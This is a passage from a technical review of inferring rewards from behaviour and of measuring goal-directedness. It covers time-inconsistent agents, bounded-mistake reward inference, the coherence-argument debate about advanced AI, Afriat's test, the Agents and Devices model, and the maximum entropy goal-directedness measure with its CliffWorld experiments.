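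Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of dealing with this conflict. A resolute agent keeps to its initial plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins. All three would behave alike under exponential discounting, because it is the only kind under which preferences never reverse over time.

An observer who saw the naive agent and assumed ordinary optimality, with rewards of 0 for going home, would infer that it likes paying for memberships. Knowing the correct model would prevent this mistake but would not identify the reward. The two rewards below produce the same naive behaviour, including the same probabilities if the agent applies the softmax function to its action values:

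| Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a membership | −1 | 14 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

Reward B lowers the reward for both options at the gym by 30 and raises the reward for joining by 15. These changes cancel out when the agent decides whether to join, because it gives the next step half weight. Suppose an adviser looks for this person's best plan using consistent discounting at γ = 0.9. Joining and exercising is worth 8.9 under reward A, which makes it the best plan, but −3.1 under reward B, where the best plan is to go home at once.

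Skalse and Abate prove that this happens for any reward and in almost every environment with a bounded number of steps, unless γ equals the weight the agent gives to the next step. In the gym, γ = 0.5 would make the two rewards agree. If γ matches that weight but the discounting differs at longer delays, the rewards still disagree in some environments. The theorems cover noisy versions of all three kinds of agent, but not an observer who assumes the wrong discounting rule.

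### Bounding the agent's mistakes

The observer can assume a limit on how much return an agent loses through mistakes, without modelling how it makes them. In 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed this for records from several imperfect agents that pursue the same reward. The observer states a bound ε_k for each agent k. A reward fits if, under that reward, each agent's return is within ε_k of the best possible return.

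These conditions are linear, so a computer can test them efficiently. A small enough bound rules out the negated reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's table, because under that reward the agent would fall short by the maximum amount. The bound is a normative assumption that restricts the planner without specifying it.

Adding an agent never enlarges the set of fitting rewards, and Kim and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the set shrinks when rewards and visit frequencies are each rescaled to add up to 1. For example, if earlier agents used two room-action pairs and a new one spends half its discounted time on other pairs, the set shrinks if the new agent's bound is below 0.25. Kim and colleagues also prove that the observer can recover rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no agent comes close to that policy, provided that the agents' different strengths together rule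 out the wrong rewards.

They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each agent knew how to use only one portal. The measure was how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so lower numbers are better:

| Method | One agent | Twenty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mistakes | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum-entropy fitting | 0.564 | 0.550 |

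Maximum-entropy fitting gives high rewards to common actions, and 19 of the 20 agents ignored the shortcut at each portal. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on records from simulated agents that could each use one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum-entropy fitting.

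The method needs a bound for each agent, which can't be determined from behaviour alone. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward, while a very loose one excludes little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but this check requires some independent knowledge of what counts as success. A constant reward also satisfies every bound. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues select the reward under which the agents most outperform a policy that the observer already believes to be bad.

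## Checking whether a reward explanation says anything

Almost any behaviour is optimal under some reward, so saying that an agent maximises a reward rules nothing out unless we restrict the reward, the agent or both. The same problem affects a much-discussed argument about advanced AI, which starts from the claim that such systems will maximise expected utility.

### Coherence and goal-directedness

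Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) gives the example of an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, spending $150 to end up where it began. According to coherence arguments, an agent can avoid such losses only if its preferences are consistent, and an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argued that strong optimisation would remove every such loss that people could predict, so highly capable systems would look coherent to us. Some people concluded that these systems would also be goal-directed, in the everyday sense of steering towards particular outcomes and gathering resources to reach them.

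Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that this conclusion does not follow. If whole histories count as states, any deterministic policy maximises a reward function that rewards the actions the policy takes. Even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function, but nobody would call it goal-directed. Anyone who predicts goal-directed behaviour therefore needs a further premise, such as that people will choose to build systems that care about outcomes.

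Ngo largely agrees with Shah and attributes the difficulty to how outcomes are defined. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the traveller may prefer histories that contain a round trip, and no series of choices is incoherent. If outcomes are momentary states with fixed values, the round trip is incoherent whenever the traveller could have stayed put. But some reasonable goals can't be defined in terms of momentary states. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and there may be no single moment that contains a record of all those readings. The traveller also never returns to the same state, because they are older by the end of the trip. An observer can find incoherence only after deciding which differences between states to ignore. Ngo later lost confidence in these two definitions but still stands by the broad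 argument.

Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) replies that Shah's argument concerns which behaviours are logically possible, but what matters is how probable they are. Grace also argues that coherence constrains an agent's behaviour and internal preferences jointly. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer can invent a utility function that makes these choices ideal. But if the program really contains separate preferences for money and for a better membership, and weighs them inconsistently, the program or its makers have a reason to correct it. Grace expects corrections to reduce waste and leave most preferences in place, so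 the program would pursue ordinary goals more effectively and would rarely turn into the twitching robot. The strength of this pressure towards coherence is unknown, and Grace notes that humans are still incoherent.

In the comments on Grace's essay, Ngo objected that nobody has yet defined such internal preferences without falling back on behaviour. He compared utility to a game character's health points, which are related to real health but would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver. Shah and Grace found that they mostly agreed. Shah accepted that a system with some drive towards outcomes has a reason to become more consistent, and doubted only that intelligence implies having any such drive. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes a different premise. It denies that any theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility must pursue strategies that are worse than an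 available alternative.

Shah's logical point is correct, and Grace's argument doesn't contradict it. But Grace describes a pressure on the agent's internal preferences. An observer who has only a record of behaviour can't use that pressure to decide whether a particular reward explains the behaviour, and has to test the reward itself.

### Rewards that can copy the policy

The easiest check is whether the reward depends on the action. If it does, it can be set highest for the observed action in every state, so the observer knows before looking at the record that some reward will fit. A reward that depends only on the room can make just two of the four deterministic policies in the two-room world uniquely optimal, so seeing "switch in Left, stay in Right" slightly supports the explanation.

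A reward formula that leaves out the action can still reward the action if the state records it. For example, if the state includes the agent's last action, a reward of 1 for every state in which that action was "stay" makes staying in both rooms the only optimal policy. A language model's state always records its actions, because the state is the text so far, including every token the model has chosen.

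Agents can care about their actions, for instance because walking takes effort. A reward on actions may therefore be correct, but the evidence for it has to come from something other than its fit to the observed behaviour.

### Behaviour in new environments

A better test is whether the reward predicts behaviour in an environment that the observer did not use for fitting. Suppose builders rewire the doors so that "stay" moves the agent to the other room and "switch" leaves it where it is. After observing "switch in Left, stay in Right" in the old environment, an observer could make these predictions for the new one:

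| Basis of the prediction | Action in Left | Action in Right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 for being in Right | Stay | Switch |
| Reward of 1 for the observed action | Switch | Stay |
| Copying the old policy | Switch | Stay |
| Constant reward | Either | Either |

If the agent now stays in Left and switches in Right, the reward for being in Right has predicted behaviour that neither imitation nor a constant reward could predict. If the agent repeats its old actions, it ends up in Left and remains there. A room reward fits this new record only if it is at least as high in Left as in Right. The old record required the reverse, so only constant room rewards fit both. The observer should first give the agent time to learn about the doors, since an agent with a mistaken belief about them would also fail the test.

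*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines agency in terms of this kind of adaptation. A rock may happen to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

If the agent randomises, the observer can compare the log-probabilities that each prediction assigns to the new actions. The rewards that Shehab and colleagues fitted in one grid narrowly passed this test in two altered grids.

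### Afriat's test

Economists have a classic test of the same kind. A single purchase can never refute utility maximisation, but purchases from several budgets can. In 1967 Sydney Afriat considered a record of prices p_t and the baskets x_t that a shopper bought at those prices. He proved that some utility function for which more is always better fits the record exactly when there are numbers u_t, and positive numbers m_t, such that

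u_s ≤ u_t + m_t · (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t.

Here p_t·x_s is what basket s would have cost at the prices of purchase t.

For example, a shopper with $10 buys 4 apples and 2 loaves when apples cost $2 and loaves $1. When the prices are swapped, the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2m₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2m₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2m₁ − 2m₂, which is impossible for positive m₁ and m₂, so no such utility function fits.

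A record can fail the test because of two assumptions. The first, that more is always better, rules out a constant utility. The second is that utility depends only on what the shopper buys. If it could also depend on the prices, every record would pass, just as every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward on actions.

Passing the test may still mean little, because a shopper who picked a random point on each of these two budget lines would violate the inequalities only one time in nine. If one budget lay entirely inside the other, no pair of choices could violate the inequalities. An observer of the two-room world has the same problem if the new environments differ too little from the old one.

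Afriat also suggested measuring how badly a record fails by the share of each budget we must assume the shopper wastes for the choices to pass. For this shopper, the share is a fifth. The measure resembles the bounds on mistakes that Kim and colleagues use for imperfect agents.

### Agents and devices

If no second environment is available, the observer can check whether the reward takes fewer bits to describe than the policy it explains. In a world with twenty states and two actions, listing a deterministic policy takes 20 bits, while naming a single rewarded state takes about 4.3 bits. Only twenty rewards have this form, and each makes at most one policy uniquely optimal. If the agent's actions were random, the chance that one of these rewards would make its policy uniquely optimal would be below one in 50,000. A reward for taking the observed action in each state fails the test because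 it takes as many bits to describe as the policy. The comparison assumes a fixed behaviour model, since simplicity alone cannot separate an agent's reward from its way of planning.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may describe a system by its goals when this helps us predict it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The case for describing goals is clearer for a network that plays Go well, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a description of its weights.

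In their model, an agent pursues a goal and sometimes makes mistakes, while a device maps its inputs directly to actions. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [ P(record | agent) + P(record | device) ].

Each probability on the right is an average over all the agents or all the devices considered. The calculation penalises complexity because a flexible family has to spread its probability over many possible behaviours, leaving less for each.

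Orseau and colleagues tested it on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal. A device chose its move from its last move and the type of cell in front of it, which allows about 10^14 deterministic devices. The table shows the negative log-probability of each path, so the lower number marks the better description:

| Path | Device | Agent |
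|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are about 950 to 1. The odds also favour an agent for the inefficient path, because a device would be even less likely to reach that balloon.

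For the agent that changes balloons, the goal-based description beats the device description only because Orseau and colleagues let the goal change during the run. If the goal must be stationary, the score is 92.1 and the device description wins.

The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. If the observer had allowed a reward for walking in circles, the first path would have looked like an agent's. Orseau and colleagues note that everything may look like an agent if agents can imitate every device with little penalty, and in that case they suggest penalising long reward functions more heavily.

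### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a reward predicts behaviour than a random guess would. For each average reward that an agent could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it. In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies π_β for that reward, where β = 1/λ measures how closely the agent follows it. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π with k actions is

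MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/k) ) ], summed over steps.

In the paper's main example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal probability and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction uses β = log 2 = 0.69, which also gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

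To find β, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It computes the soft-optimal policy for the current β.
2. It subtracts that policy's expected reward from the observed policy's.
3. It changes β in proportion to the difference.

For the mouse, starting from β = 0, the first difference is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, so β rises. The average log-probability is a concave function of β, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a lower peak. If the reward is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the reward's parameters in a similar way. If the reward is a neural network, the algorithm may not find the best reward, so the result is only a lower bound.

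A constant reward, or any other reward the agent cannot affect, always scores zero because its soft-optimal policy is random. Multiplying a reward by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the score a negative sign in such cases.

They admit that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the reward may depend freely on the actions. Their remedy is to measure goal-directedness with respect to variables that exclude the actions, such as the states. In the two-room world, if the agent starts in each room with equal probability and later steps count for less as usual, the best scores are:

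| Policy | Reward on rooms and actions | Reward on rooms only |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in Left, stay in Right | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Stay in both rooms | 6.93 | 0 |
| Switch in Left with probability 0.8, stay in Right with 0.9 | 3.41 | 3.36 |
| Toss a coin in both rooms | 0 | 0 |

The third policy shows an advantage of measuring how much a reward predicts over testing for an exact fit. No reward on rooms reproduces that policy exactly, but a reward for Right accounts for 98% of what any reward could predict about it.

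### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent walks from the top left corner to a goal in the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and a wind blows the agent one square further up with probability 0.3. The goal pays 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. In one experiment they enlarged the goal and scored optimal policies. In another they scored policies that deviated at random from the optimal one, at a rate ε. The last column gives the average score for rewards on states that a neural network found:

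| Policy | Environment's own reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of length 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the true reward falls as the goal gets easier, because success is then weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. Their results mostly show this fall, though the score rises again for the largest goal. The network's score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its path better than the true reward does. An observer who chose the reward with the highest score would therefore choose the wrong one, even though the agent is optimal for the true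 reward.

Random deviations at a rate of only 0.1 reduce the score for the true reward to 2.4, probably because a soft-optimal agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than ones that lose little, whereas the randomly deviating agent steps towards the cliff as readily as in any other wrong direction. A low score can therefore come from a wrong model of the agent's mistakes.

### Variables and environments

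The score depends on what the observer measures. MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be misleadingly low if a policy pursues something the observer left out. Recording a variable in more or less detail can also change the score. They treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, which need not mean that the policy has none.

The score also describes behaviour only in the situations the agent meets. Two policies that differ only in their first action can lead to different parts of the environment and get very different scores. Testing the agent after changes to the environment might separate lasting goals from accidental ones, but MacDermott and colleagues leave this to future work. Their method also requires running other policies in the environment, and it may take too much computation in large environments.

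Later work has tried to separate goals from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully. A model scores 1 if it uses them fully and 0 if it performs no better than random. A model that measures blocks badly can therefore still score 1 at building a tower, if it builds as well as its measurements allow. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), language-model agents chose fewer optimal moves as grids became larger and more crowded with obstacles, a decline that poor planning could produce as easily as a weak goal. But both studies start from a known task, so neither method finds an unknown reward.

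Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want any cheese, that particular piece, or any food. If two mice react to each other, the model of a single agent in a passive environment no longer fits, and the alternatives quickly require too much computation. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

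Experiments can test part of this disagreement. Replacing the cheese with bread can separate hunger from a taste for cheese, and swapping one piece of cheese for another can show whether the mouse wanted that particular piece. But someone still has to decide which replacements to try and which differences to record. Two observers who choose differently can give the same mouse different scores without either making a mistake, so a score is hard to interpret unless it is reported with its variables and environments.
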